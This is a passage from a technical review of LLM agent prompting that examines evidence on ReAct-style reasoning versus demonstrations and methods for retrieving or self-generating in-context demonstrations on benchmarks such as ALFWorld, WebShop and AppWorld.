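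Every prompt was tested on the same games, so a paired analysis, which counts the games the agent won with one prompt but lost with the other, would usually give narrower intervals. This analysis needs the result of each game, which the published averages don't include.

The intervals also leave out variation between sets of demonstrations, which may be larger than the variation they include. Each condition used one fixed set, but Yao and colleagues' six versions of the ReAct prompt scored between 48% and 71% on PaLM. A 19-point gain from rewriting one set might be smaller or larger with another.

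A discrepancy between the preprint and the journal version of the study gives a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. The preprint's appendix identifies its GPT-4 as the 0613 version, but the journal tables list the same scores under the 0314 version and add new ones for 0613. If the preprint is right, both sets of scores come from the same model. They differ by six games out of 60 for the prompt with failures and by four or fewer for every other prompt.

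### Models that never really played

GPT-4o scored zero with every prompt, including Act-only, because it explained its choices before each command and the program accepted only the bare command. Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write a more tolerant parser for one model because the others did not need one. That treats the models equally, but a zero caused by formatting gives no information about reasoning or demonstrations. Llama 3.1 8B also scored zero, repeating invalid actions until it ran out of steps.

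The Claude models scored zero with the original prompt, so Bhambri and colleagues added an instruction to give one action at a time and no "extra information". Opus and Sonnet then worked, but Haiku still failed. The same instruction reduced GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 1%, so they ran the OpenAI models without it. Claude and the OpenAI models therefore had different prompts, and the request for brevity in Claude's prompt could affect how it used thoughts.

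The WebShop scores are too low to compare the prompts, because changing the thoughts of an agent that almost always fails can't lower its score much. Every score in the main experiment was 8% or less, compared with 40% for ReAct in Yao and colleagues' experiment with PaLM. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 1.12% with Act-only prompting and 1.04% with ReAct, and its highest score was 3.48%.

Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the shopping requests no longer resembled the demonstration because they were sampled randomly. This is unlikely to fully explain the low scores, because Yao and colleagues reached 40% using one demonstration, about deodorant, for requests of every kind. GPT-4o's ReAct score on 500 requests also differs between the main results (2.24%) and an additional experiment (4%). The main results include a score of 1.12%, which would be 5.6 of 500 requests, so they cannot be plain success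 rates from a single run.

### Later tests of the same question

*ReflAct* cites the 2024 preprint as a reason to doubt ReAct's usual thoughts. It then reports a similar comparison on the same 134 ALFWorld games, with one demonstration. The models are newer and include the two that had scored zero. In its ReAct condition, the agent writes a thought and an action at every step. "Plan once" means the agent reasons only at the first step.

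| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | Plan once | Compare state with goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 | 53.0 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 83.6 |

A single plan did at least as well as ReAct with all four models, which is consistent with what Bhambri and colleagues found about where the reasoning goes. But all four models did better with thoughts than without, which conflicts with their findings about the value of reasoning, though only the 28-point gain for Llama 3.1 70B is large enough to rule out chance on its own. A single plan also did worse than ReAct in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 14.7% of tasks there with one plan and 27.5% with ReAct, perhaps because the model lost track of the plan as the task went on.

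The content of the thoughts mattered most for Llama 3.1 8B, whose score doubled when it compared its situation with its goal. But the demonstrations contained the same kind of comparison, so this gain, too, could come from the thoughts the model read, the thoughts it wrote, or both.

A smaller experiment in *ReflAct* separates the effect of the reasoning from that of the demonstrations. It stops an ALFWorld game after the agent has opened a microwave to heat an apple, and inserts different thoughts before the next action. The demonstrations and all earlier steps stay the same. With no thought, `heat` was the most likely action, but other commands had noticeable probabilities. A relevant thought made the right action more likely, and two misleading thoughts pushed the model towards wrong ones. So at least in this case, the thought influenced the model's next action.

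To measure the effect over all 134 games, *ReflAct* computes the entropy of the model's choice of action, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

The sum runs over the possible actions a. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average entropy was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to 3.4 and 1.35 equally likely actions. Thoughts concentrated the model's choices on fewer actions, which helps only when the thoughts are right. With both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, the agent won some games without thoughts but lost the same games with them.

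*MetaAct* (2026) kept the demonstrations fixed and changed only the kind of thought, on 60 ScienceWorld tasks. Thoughts that compared the state with the goal raised the average score, which gives partial credit, from 27.5 to 31.9, and reduced the average number of steps from 24.5 to 17.9. But the agent completed only three tasks with each kind of thought, because neither kind prevented an irreversible mistake that made it fail most tasks. A version that restricted the agent's actions to prevent this mistake completed 18.

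Formatting errors still interfere with such comparisons on newer models. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports no ALFWorld score for ReAct with Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-R1, because both kept producing malformed commands. With Qwen3-235B, ReAct completed 61% of the games overall, ranging from 38% of the cooling tasks to 96% of the simplest tasks. Without an Act-only baseline, we can't tell from these figures what the thoughts contributed.

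### What a fair rerun would need

Before any comparison, the scaffold should give every model a fair chance to act. It should list the commands in the prompt, so that a mismatched demonstration changes the example without hiding a command the agent needs. It should also use function calling or a tolerant parser, and report the share of invalid actions. Thoughts should not count towards the step limit.

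Other parts of the scaffold have to stay the same too, because they can also have a large effect on the score. *AgentSpec* (2026) is a study that combines reasoning, memory and reflection components in controlled ways. In one set of its tests, the success rate of a ReAct agent running on GPT-5 mini ranged from 0.2 to 0.5, depending only on the agent's memory component.

The experiment should then cross the two ingredients, testing each kind of thought with each kind of demonstration. Bhambri and colleagues came closest with GPT-3.5-Turbo:

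| Demonstrations | No thoughts | Placebo | Plan first | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two matching | 34.3 | 30.0 | 46.6 | 27.6 |
| Two mismatched | Not tested | Not tested | 10.4 | 1.6 |
| None, only instructions | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Results for the empty cells would be the most informative. If the demonstrations alone produce the score, adding thoughts should not raise it in any row. If thoughts help a model adapt an example, they should help most with mismatched demonstrations, where copying is not enough. An Act-only prompt with mismatched demonstrations would test this directly. Each cell also needs several sets of demonstrations, because a single set may happen to suit one condition.

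A further comparison should separate the effect of the thoughts a model reads in its demonstrations from the effect of those it writes. The experimenter can keep the thoughts in the demonstrations and stop the model from writing its own, or edit the model's thoughts during the run. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) describes a protocol for editing Qwen3.5-35B's steps during the run. A trained judge examines each proposed step, and when it rates a step as unhelpful, the program replaces only the reasoning, only the action, or both. A control condition revises steps at random with the same frequency. This method also suits agents that have no demonstrations.

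Models trained to reason may still produce hidden reasoning when the prompt contains no thoughts, so an Act-only prompt would no longer mean acting without reasoning. The experimenter has to switch that reasoning off, or set it to the same level in every condition and report how much the model used. The experimenter would also have to remove the 100-token limit on each output, which Bhambri and colleagues adopted from Yao and colleagues, because it could cut a reasoning model off before it acts.

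Finally, the test needs more games. With scores near 50% and an unpaired comparison, 60 games per prompt give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 26 points, and 134 games give the same chance of detecting a difference of about 17. Detecting a ten-point difference takes roughly 390 games per prompt. A paired analysis needs fewer, but ALFWorld's 134 games would probably still be too few to detect many of the disputed effects, which are small. A rerun should therefore add a second environment where the agents' success rates aren't close to 0% or 100%.

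## Choosing demonstrations for each task

An agent's success rate can fall sharply when its demonstrations don't match the task, so a single fixed prompt is risky for an agent that handles many kinds of task. A developer can instead keep a pool of solved tasks and have the program select suitable examples for each new one. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*. The model completed 50.6% of tasks with one fixed, hand-written demonstration and 65.8% with a selected set of two. About half of that gain seems to have come from using records of the agent's own successful runs instead of the hand-written demonstration.

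### Ways to pick a demonstration

A fixed prompt needs no pool of demonstrations, and the developer can proofread all of it. Random selection draws new demonstrations from the pool for each task. Researchers use it mainly as a baseline, to separate the benefit of choosing demonstrations well from the benefit of having a pool.

Random selection leaves a lot to luck. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, drew five random sets of demonstrations for judging the sentiment of film reviews, and GPT-3's accuracy ranged from 86.9% to 95.8%. They proposed using the nearest demonstrations instead:

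1. An encoder, a small neural network, converts the text of every task in the pool into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
2. The encoder does the same for the new task.
3. The program compares the new task's embedding with each one in the pool.
4. The program puts the most similar tasks into the prompt, together with their solutions.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

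cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

On 100 factual questions, GPT-3 got 46.0% right with the ten demonstrations closest to each question and 31.0% with the ten farthest. Liu and colleagues' examples suggest two reasons. First, a close demonstration can show how to read the question. When asked where the Dewey decimal system came from, GPT-3 answered "the library of Congress" with random demonstrations, but named Melvil Dewey after seeing questions about who originated other things. Second, the demonstration can contain the answer. The expected answer to a question about which city had Zeus as its patron was Olympia, and one retrieved demonstration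 mentioned the statue of Zeus at Olympia.

The encoder used to choose demonstrations has to suit the task. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, demonstrations chosen with a general-purpose encoder scored 57.5%, slightly below the 59.2% for random ones. Using an encoder with extra training on comparing sentences raised the score to 62.4%.

Similar tasks are not always the most useful ones, so Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, trained a retriever on usefulness itself. For each solved example, with input x and correct output y, their program first finds 50 candidates with similar outputs. It uses BM25, an older search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. A language model then scores each candidate e by the probability it gives to the correct output after reading the candidate and the input:

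s(e) = p(y | e, x)

The five best candidates become positive examples and the five worst become negative ones. The program uses them to train two encoders, one for new inputs and one for demonstrations, so that an input's embedding is close to those of the demonstrations that help with it. The MTOP task is to convert commands such as "call Zoey's wife" into formal queries. On it, GPT-Neo got 7.3% right with random demonstrations, 48.7% with the nearest by embedding, 52.9% with those chosen by BM25 and 64.2% with those chosen by the trained retriever.

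A trained retriever needs many solved examples, and it may not suit a stronger model than the one used for scoring. It also fits agents poorly, because the scoring relies on a single correct output, while many trajectories can complete the same task.

### Matching tokens and covering the whole task

A single embedding for a whole text can blur its details. BERTScore-Recall, or BSR, gives every token its own embedding, which also depends on the surrounding words. If x_i are the token embeddings of the new task and z_j those of a task in the pool, then

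BSR(x, z) = Σ_i w_i · max_j (x_i · z_j)

For each token in the new task, the program finds the best match in the candidate. It then averages the match scores using weights w_i, which add up to 1 and can be equal or higher for rare words. Only the new task's tokens need a match, so extra material in a candidate doesn't lower its score.

All of these methods score each candidate separately, so the top two may be nearly the same. *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Gardner and Singh, 2023) illustrates this with the request "Add a meeting with Jim and his manager for tomorrow". Ranking by similarity selects two requests to meet Jim tomorrow, and neither shows how to find someone's manager.

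To see how this happens, suppose embeddings had only three numbers, one for scheduling, one for Jim and tomorrow, and one for finding a manager. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, without such clear meanings. The new request is (2, 2, 1), which has length 3.

| | Request in the pool | Embedding | Cosine with the new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Add a meeting with Jim tomorrow | (1, 1, 0) | 0.94 |
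| B | Add an appointment with Jim for tomorrow | (2, 1, 0) | 0.89 |
| C | Schedule a meeting with Doug and his boss | (1, 0, 1) | 0.71 |

For A, the cosine is (2·1 + 2·1 + 1·0) / (3·√2) = 0.94. A and B are the two nearest requests, and both have a zero for finding a manager.

Gupta, Gardner and Singh instead score a whole set Z of demonstrations:

cover(Z) = Σ_s max_{z in Z} c(s, z)

Here s runs over the aspects of the new task, and c(s, z) measures how well demonstration z covers aspect s. Each aspect counts once, at the best coverage any demonstration in the set gives it. In the example, the aspects are the three numbers, and c(s, z) is the product of the matching numbers after scaling each embedding to length 1. A and B together score 0.60 + 0.47 + 0 = 1.07, while A and C score 0.47 + 0.47 + 0.24 = 1.18. A and C score higher because C includes a manager, even though C's request is less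 similar to the new one than B's.

Comparing every possible set would take too long, so the program builds one greedily, repeatedly adding the candidate that raises coverage most. When no candidate raises it further, the program resets coverage to zero and continues until it has enough demonstrations. Set-BSR uses this method with the task's tokens as the aspects.

The table shows accuracy in per cent with eight demonstrations. The first two columns give results for Codex, an OpenAI model for code, on converting requests into formal commands. The last column gives results for the much smaller GPT-Neo on film reviews.

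| Selection | Formal commands, average | Commands in new combinations | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.7 | 7.4 | 86.9 |
| Cosine | 53.4 | 11.9 | 81.9 |
| BSR | 61.2 | 31.5 | 90.9 |
| Set-BSR | 70.3 | 61.2 | 61.5 |

Set-BSR helped most when a request combined parts that no single demonstration contained. It did far worse than random selection on film reviews. Judging a review takes one decision, so there are no parts to combine, and the search for uncovered words can bring in irrelevant reviews. Set-BSR also covers only what the task's wording mentions. If the request is to pay back a flatmate, the method doesn't look for demonstrations of unmentioned steps such as logging in or reading through several pages of transactions.

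More recently, *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that balancing similarity and variety was key to selecting examples for relation extraction, the task of identifying how two things in a sentence are related.

### What a demonstration conveys

Retrieving a similar task makes most sense if the model uses the solution that comes with it, but an influential experiment suggested that models may hardly do so. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested 12 models on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points.

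Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. When inputs and labels were no longer paired, performance was about the same as with no demonstrations. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly convey the label space (the possible answers), the kind of input to expect and the format. The model has already learned in training to recognize positive reviews.

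Later studies found that this conclusion was too general. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) fitted a line to each of 17 datasets,

y = β_0 + β_1 · s

where s is the percentage of correct labels in the demonstrations and y is the model's accuracy. In the paper's own set-up the slope β_1 averaged 0.309, so ten percentage points fewer correct labels cost about three points of accuracy. But the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 for a hate-speech dataset. Many of the flattest lines came from tasks the models could barely do, where correct demonstrations had little effect to lose.

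The effect of wrong labels in demonstrations also depends on model size. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed every label in the demonstrations. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the reversed labels, while small models hardly changed their answers. Training on instructions made models less likely to follow reversed labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that small models matched reversed labels in only about half of their predictions on two sentiment tasks, no better than guessing.

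Random labels also show the model every possible answer. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave all eight demonstrations the same label, and accuracy on items with the opposite label fell to 12% or less in six models of up to 8 billion parameters. With nonsense words as labels, the models put 42% to 67% of the probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the correct answer. They treated the labels in the demonstrations as the complete list of options. An agent could treat the commands in its demonstrations the same way, which would help explain why ALFWorld agents failed when no demonstration contained a command they needed.

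*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) argues that a demonstration with the right answer can still mislead a model if its phrasing or subject differs too much from the task.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* that the labels on retrieved demonstrations strongly influence a model's predictions. They had models sort political texts into categories, and when they changed only the labels on the retrieved texts, the predictions moved towards the new labels. Written definitions of the categories weakened this effect but didn't remove it. This suggests that an agent could follow an old trajectory in its demonstration pool instead of a new rule in its instructions, so a developer who changes the rules should also check the pool.

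There are good reasons to doubt that Min and colleagues' result carries over to agents. A random label is right half the time when there are only two options, but a random command is almost never right. A model learns what "positive" means in training, but the prompt has to supply the name and arguments of an unfamiliar API. A wrong action also changes the observations that later steps depend on. Min and colleagues tested only classification and multiple choice, and noted that pairing problems with random chains of reasoning significantly lowers performance.

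The direct evidence supports this. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) gave a fine-tuned model demonstrations from either the best possible policy or a random one. In five-step tasks, the model fell 3% to 5% short of the best result with demonstrations from the best policy and about 20% short with random ones. In tasks of 10 and 15 steps, the difference was smaller, about 15% against 20%. With models that process sound, *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) found that shuffling the labels did not affect whether outputs followed the format but noticeably worsened speech transcription, where the output, like an agent's actions, is not chosen from a short list.

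Demonstrations may also help a model use what it has observed about an environment. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) used demonstrations that each contained observations from a small world and a task about its hidden structure. Such demonstrations improved results on ARC-AGI puzzles, web-agent tasks and the board game Othello.

### Selecting trajectories in AppWorld

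Gupta, Singh and colleagues needed a pool of solved tasks, but AppWorld's training tasks come without trajectories in the agent's format. They had GPT-4o produce them in a loop:

1. For each unsolved task, the program picks the most similar task that the agent has already solved and puts its trajectory in the prompt.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. AppWorld's unit tests check the result, including whether the agent changed anything it shouldn't have.
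4. If every test passes, the trajectory joins the pool. Otherwise the program tries the task again in the next round.

Early successes help with later tasks. The loop solved 141 of the 147 training and development tasks without anyone having to write a trajectory by hand. But the loop requires a reliable automatic check, which many real tasks lack.

The table shows GPT-4o's results on the 168 standard test tasks, made from 56 templates with three variants each. Variants may, for example, make the same request with different details. "Repeated runs" is the percentage of tasks the agent completed in more than one run, and "all variants" is the percentage of templates for which it completed all three.

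| Demonstrations | Completed | Repeated runs | All variants | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 22.0 | 15.2 | 21.9 |
| One fixed, hand-written | 50.6 | 40.5 | 30.4 | 14.6 |
| One random | 58.9 | 43.5 | 37.5 | 14.8 |
| One similar, cosine | 64.0 | 57.1 | 44.6 | 13.4 |
| One similar, BSR | 61.0 | 52.4 | 44.6 | 13.5 |
| Two random | 58.9 | 45.8 | 33.9 | 13.8 |
| Two similar, cosine | 63.7 | 57.1 | 44.6 | 12.6 |
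| Two similar, BSR | 64.9 | 59.5 | 50.0 | 12.2 |
| Set of two, Set-BSR | 65.8 | 61.3 | 53.6 | 11.5 |

Prompting with a random trajectory from the pool scored 8.3 points higher than prompting with the hand-written one. Gupta, Singh and colleagues describe the hand-written trajectory as simplified, so it may have left out details that real runs include. Choosing a trajectory by cosine similarity added another 5.1 points, and using a set of two trajectories added 1.8 more.

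With 168 tasks, the 95% interval for the difference between two of these completion rates is roughly ±10 points, so demonstrations clearly help, but the ranking of the selection methods is uncertain. The other columns are stronger evidence for selection, which may improve an agent's consistency more than its average completion rate. Compared with two random demonstrations, Set-BSR raised the share of tasks completed in repeated runs from 45.8% to 61.3%, and the share of templates with all variants completed from 33.9% to 53.6%. Without demonstrations, the agent completed all variants of only 15.2% of templates.

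Adding a second demonstration didn't help when the program chose it by cosine similarity, as we would expect from the example of Jim's manager. It seemed to help with BSR and Set-BSR, but trajectories are expensive to include because the scaffold sends them to the model again at every step. Each additional demonstration used on the order of 100,000 tokens per task, and going from one to two raised the average cost per task by 40%. Set-BSR offset part of the cost of demonstrations because the agent using it took about half as many steps as the agent without demonstrations.

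### Selecting again at each step

A whole trajectory contains steps that are irrelevant to the new task, and a demonstration at the top of the prompt can be far from the point where the agent needs it. Gupta, Singh and colleagues therefore also tested snippets of trajectories. After each step, the program uses BSR to compare the agent's latest thought with every thought in the pool, and selects up to two that score at least 0.85. For each match, it adds the thought, action and observation, plus the step that came next, to the end of the prompt for one step. For example, if the agent writes that it needs to find the login command for Venmo, the prompt will include how an earlier run found a login command and what happened afterwards.

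Snippets added few tokens and generally improved agents that had fewer or less suitable trajectories. But they didn't improve the best configuration, which used Set-BSR and completed 65.8% of the standard tasks with or without them. Snippets are therefore mainly useful when full trajectories cost too much or don't fit in the context window.

Another way to shorten demonstrations is to split each task into subtasks in advance and retrieve a trajectory for each one. This reduced the cost but worked less well than ReAct, probably because the agent had to plan before seeing any of the environment.

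Two earlier systems from 2024 also selected demonstrations for agents. Synapse used whole trajectories as examples, while TRAD retrieved single steps by matching thoughts, similar to how snippets work. According to Gupta, Singh and colleagues, both focused on web navigation, where the main difficulty was the size of each web page rather than the number of steps.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DICE*, replace all the demonstrations at every step. They distinguish between transferable knowledge, which also applies to the new task, and details that belong only to the demonstration and could mislead the agent. Their ideal choice is the demonstration d that minimizes

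J = I(d; TK) − β · I(TK; A)

where TK is the transferable knowledge in d, A is the agent's next action and β is a positive weight. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The formula favours knowledge that omits most of the demonstration's details but predicts the next action well.

DICE can't compute its ideal formula directly, because it depends on the agent's next action, which doesn't exist yet. Instead, a small language model summarizes the transferable knowledge in each demonstration and in the agent's current situation, and the program picks the demonstrations whose summaries are closest to the situation's by cosine similarity. This makes DICE a nearest-neighbour method. The paper's mathematical guarantee applies to the ideal formula, not to this approximation.

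With GPT-3.5-Turbo, DICE raised ReAct's exact-match score on 500 HotpotQA questions from 32.1% to 41.4%, and its success rate on 134 ALFWorld games from 57.5% to 67.9%. The HotpotQA gain is too large to be due to chance, but the ALFWorld gain is of borderline statistical significance. Some of the improvement may come from the pool of demonstrations, because DICE used trajectories from successful agent runs while plain ReAct kept its original prompt. DICE also changes the beginning of the prompt at every step, which would lose most of the discount for repeated input. Snippets avoid this because they go at the end of the prompt.

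### Unseen apps and trained agents

AppWorld's 417 harder tasks include apps that are not in the pool. Demonstrations still helped there, presumably because they show general habits such as reading an API's description before calling it. The table compares GPT-4o with versions of Qwen 2.5 32B that Chen and colleagues trained for AppWorld in 2025.

| Agent | Standard: completed | Standard: all variants | Harder: completed | Harder: all variants |
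|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one fixed demonstration | 50.6 | 30.4 | 33.6 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o, Set-BSR | 65.8 | 53.6 | 38.7 | 24.8 |
| GPT-4o, Set-BSR and snippets | 65.8 | 53.6 | 38.2 | 23.4 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on successful runs | 47.9 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 58.0 | 36.8 | 39.5 | 22.4 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning (LOOP) | 71.3 | 53.6 | 45.7 | 26.6 |

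On the standard tasks, GPT-4o with selected demonstrations completed more than every trained agent except the best one. On the harder tasks, three trained agents completed more than GPT-4o. The comparison shows that prompting can be a practical alternative to training, but because the models differ, it doesn't show which method adds more. A developer who can't train the model can still retrieve demonstrations, and can update the pool without changing any weights.

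GPT-4o's trajectories also helped a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini. With Set-BSR and snippets, GPT-4o-mini's completion rate on the standard tasks was 14.3 percentage points higher than with the fixed demonstration, and it took 40% fewer steps.

### Beyond similarity

Some work from late 2026 no longer chooses demonstrations by similarity. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) selects demonstrations for a robot by how much they help when it acts, and leaves its trained policy unchanged. This criterion is closer to what a developer wants than similarity is, and it doesn't assume a single correct output, but measuring usefulness takes many trial runs.

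*CB-Agent* (2026) uses expert trajectories to fit a rule that scores the available actions by adjusting the probabilities the language model gives them. The rule can be reused in new situations. ReAct still uses demonstrations for reasoning and for deciding whether to think or act, but the scoring step needs none in its prompt.

*JustRUA* (2026) tested the closest possible match, a demonstration of the same task. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra controlled two robot arms and received a successful episode, which the program looked up by name, as either 16 images or about 16,000 characters of text. The agent was told to follow the episode's order and geometry without copying the coordinates. Over 42 episodes, collisions between the arms fell from six to none with either format. Dropped objects fell from 26 to 20 with images and 17 with text, but failed grasps rose slightly, from 47 to 50 with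 images and 53 with text.

### Near-duplicate tasks

Retrieval can make an agent look more capable than it is if the pool contains tasks almost identical to the test tasks. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, copying the answer to the most similar question was right for 24.0% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, compared with 28.6% for GPT-3 with random demonstrations. Even after Mishra and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their pool, a simple vote among the retrieved examples' labels, without a language model, recovered 74% to 93% of the improvement on the two datasets where retrieval clearly helped. On one set of film reviews, however, such a vote was no better than guessing, while GPT-3 with examples retrieved using the same encoder got 92.0% right.

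AppWorld seems to avoid the most obvious form of this problem, because its pool and test sets apparently share no templates. If the variants of each template stay together, the training, development, standard test and harder test sets contain 30, 19, 56 and 139 templates, which add up to the benchmark's total of 244. ALFWorld offers less protection because its test games use new rooms but the same six types of task, so a pool of solved games will nearly always contain a close match.

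If a company's agent receives the same few requests every day, a test with tasks that nearly duplicate the demonstrations gives a realistic estimate of its performance. If the requests vary, the developer should remove every task that shares a template with a test task from the demonstration pool, and report results separately for close and distant matches. Replaying the nearest trajectory with only the names changed would show how much copying alone achieves.

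### When retrieval is worth its cost

Retrieval is most useful when tasks are varied, the environment has commands or rules that the model can't infer, and a program can check solutions. AppWorld meets all three conditions. If there are only a few types of task, a fixed prompt with one demonstration of each needs no search and may work about as well, as it did for most models in ALFWorld.

The AppWorld results come from GPT-4o, which is old by late-2026 standards. Demonstrations have less room to help a newer model that already completes most tasks without them, but resending a long trajectory still adds cost. A sensible test compares no demonstrations, a fixed one, a random one from the pool and a similar one, running each option several times on the same tasks. If the similar trajectory is no better than the random one, the developer can drop the search and keep a good fixed demonstration.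 If it is better, a second trajectory is worth trying for tasks that combine several skills, preferably chosen by set selection so that it adds something new.

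## Building a store of demonstrations from the agent's own successes

Retrieval needs a pool of solved tasks, which an agent can build by practising on tasks that a program can check. Gupta, Singh and colleagues filled their AppWorld pool this way. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, studied the effect of continuing to add to such a pool. Using the small model GPT-4o-mini, their agent raised its success rate on ALFWorld's test games from 73% to 89% with no change to the model's weights.

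### Growing the store

The store begins with a few human-written trajectories: 18 for ALFWorld, 10 for InterCode-SQL and 4 for Wordcraft. In InterCode-SQL, the agent explores a database and writes a query that answers a question. In Wordcraft, it combines elements to make a new one. The agent then works through 800 to 4,000 training tasks:

1. The agent writes a thought about its situation. In ALFWorld, it has also written a plan before starting.
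2. The program finds the stored trajectories that best match the goal, the plan and the thought. From each, it copies the closest-matching step and a few neighbouring steps into the prompt.
3. The agent chooses an action, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.
4. If the task succeeded, the program adds the new trajectory to the store. Otherwise it discards the trajectory.

Sarukkai and colleagues discard failed trajectories because it is hard to tell which of their steps were good. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs. The last three rows show results with two remedies for bad stores, explained below.

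| Store | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human trajectories only | 73 | 75 | 55 |
| All successes added | 89 | 79 | 64 |
| Worst store replaced by the best | 91 | 78 | 64 |
| Best-scoring trajectory for each task | 90 | 81 | 72 |
| Both remedies | 93 | 82 | 69 |

The agent in the first row also retrieves at every step, so the gain in the second row comes from the larger store. On ALFWorld, this gain is about as large as the gain from switching to the stronger GPT-4o, which scored 88% with only the human trajectories.

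Most of the improvement comes early. The ALFWorld agent scored 84% after 100 training tasks, and the other 3,400 tasks added five points. The experiments took about 2.7 million model calls and cost roughly $3,000, but a developer could get much of the benefit for far less.

Starting with human trajectories still helps. In Wordcraft, an agent that started with an empty store improved, but after 4,000 tasks it performed worse than one that started with human trajectories.

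### Why identical runs diverge

Sarukkai and colleagues ran the same procedure five times and got stores of noticeably different quality. A language model's output varies a little between runs, so one run may solve an early task that another fails, or solve it differently. These differences grow because early trajectories become demonstrations for later tasks, which produce further demonstrations. For example, if an agent's first success involves opening every cupboard, its store is likely to fill with thorough searches, while a run in which the agent first happens to find the object on a table is likely to collect hasty ones.

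One remedy is to grow five stores in parallel. After 10 tasks, and each time the number of tasks doubles, the program compares how often the agent has succeeded with each store since the last comparison. It replaces the worst store with a copy of the best, and the two then grow separately. This preserves sets of trajectories that work well together, but it takes five times as many model calls during training.

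On its own, this remedy raised the final score only in ALFWorld, by two points. Early comparisons rest on very few tasks, so the program may delete a good store that scored poorly by chance. With 100 training tasks, the ALFWorld agent that used both remedies scored 81%, three points less than the agent that kept every success.

### Scoring each trajectory

Replacing a whole store also deletes its good trajectories. The other remedy therefore gives each trajectory τ a score based on the tasks that retrieved it:

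Q(τ) = Σ_i o_i · f_i(τ) / Σ_i f_i(τ)

Here i runs over the training tasks in which the program retrieved τ, and f_i(τ) is the number of times it did so during task i. The outcome o_i is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it failed. Suppose the program retrieved a trajectory four times in a task that succeeded, once in a task that failed and five times in another that succeeded. Its score is

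Q = (4·1 + 1·0 + 5·1) / (4 + 1 + 5) = 9/10 = 0.9

A trajectory gets its own score once it has been retrieved in at least three tasks. Until then, it receives the average success rate. For each training task, the program compares the successful trajectories from all five stores and keeps the one with the highest score.

This raised the Wordcraft score from 64% to 72%. Sarukkai and colleagues also built stores from the lowest-scoring trajectories, and these did worse than stores of the highest-scoring ones at every size in ALFWorld and Wordcraft. A trajectory's score is evidently useful, but it measures association, not cause. A trajectory retrieved mostly for easy tasks will score well even if the agent would have completed those tasks without it. Each trajectory also shares the prompt with at least five others, and they all get the same credit.

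The weights also distort the score. The program retrieves at every step, and failed runs often last longer because the agent continues to the step limit, so a failure can carry more weight than a success. If the failed task in the example had retrieved the trajectory 15 times, the score would fall from 0.9 to 9/24, or about 0.38, even though there were still two successes and one failure.

A developer can reduce the first problem by comparing only trajectories that solve the same training task, because the program tends to retrieve those trajectories for similar new tasks. To measure a trajectory's effect directly, the developer would have to leave it out of a random share of retrievals and compare the results. That takes many runs, so it is practical only for trajectories that the program retrieves often.

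### Choosing again at every step

Sarukkai and colleagues give their agent new excerpts at every step, but they don't test whether this works better than choosing excerpts once per task. Wang and colleagues make that comparison with DICE, their method of matching summaries of transferable knowledge.

DICE is based on a causal theory. Suppose a demonstration shows an agent going straight to a fridge and finding an apple. Fridges may be a sensible place to look for food, or this apple may have been there by chance. The two explanations are independent until someone sees the outcome, but then evidence for one makes the other less likely. A shared effect of two causes is called a collider. Wang and colleagues argue that a demonstration in the prompt acts as a collider between transferable knowledge and accidental details, so the details can influence the agent's next action.

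The table shows the results with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The HotpotQA column gives exact match and the other two give success rates, all in per cent.

| Demonstrations | HotpotQA | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 32.1 | 57.5 | 28.0 |
| Nearest tasks, chosen once | 34.7 | 58.2 | 30.5 |
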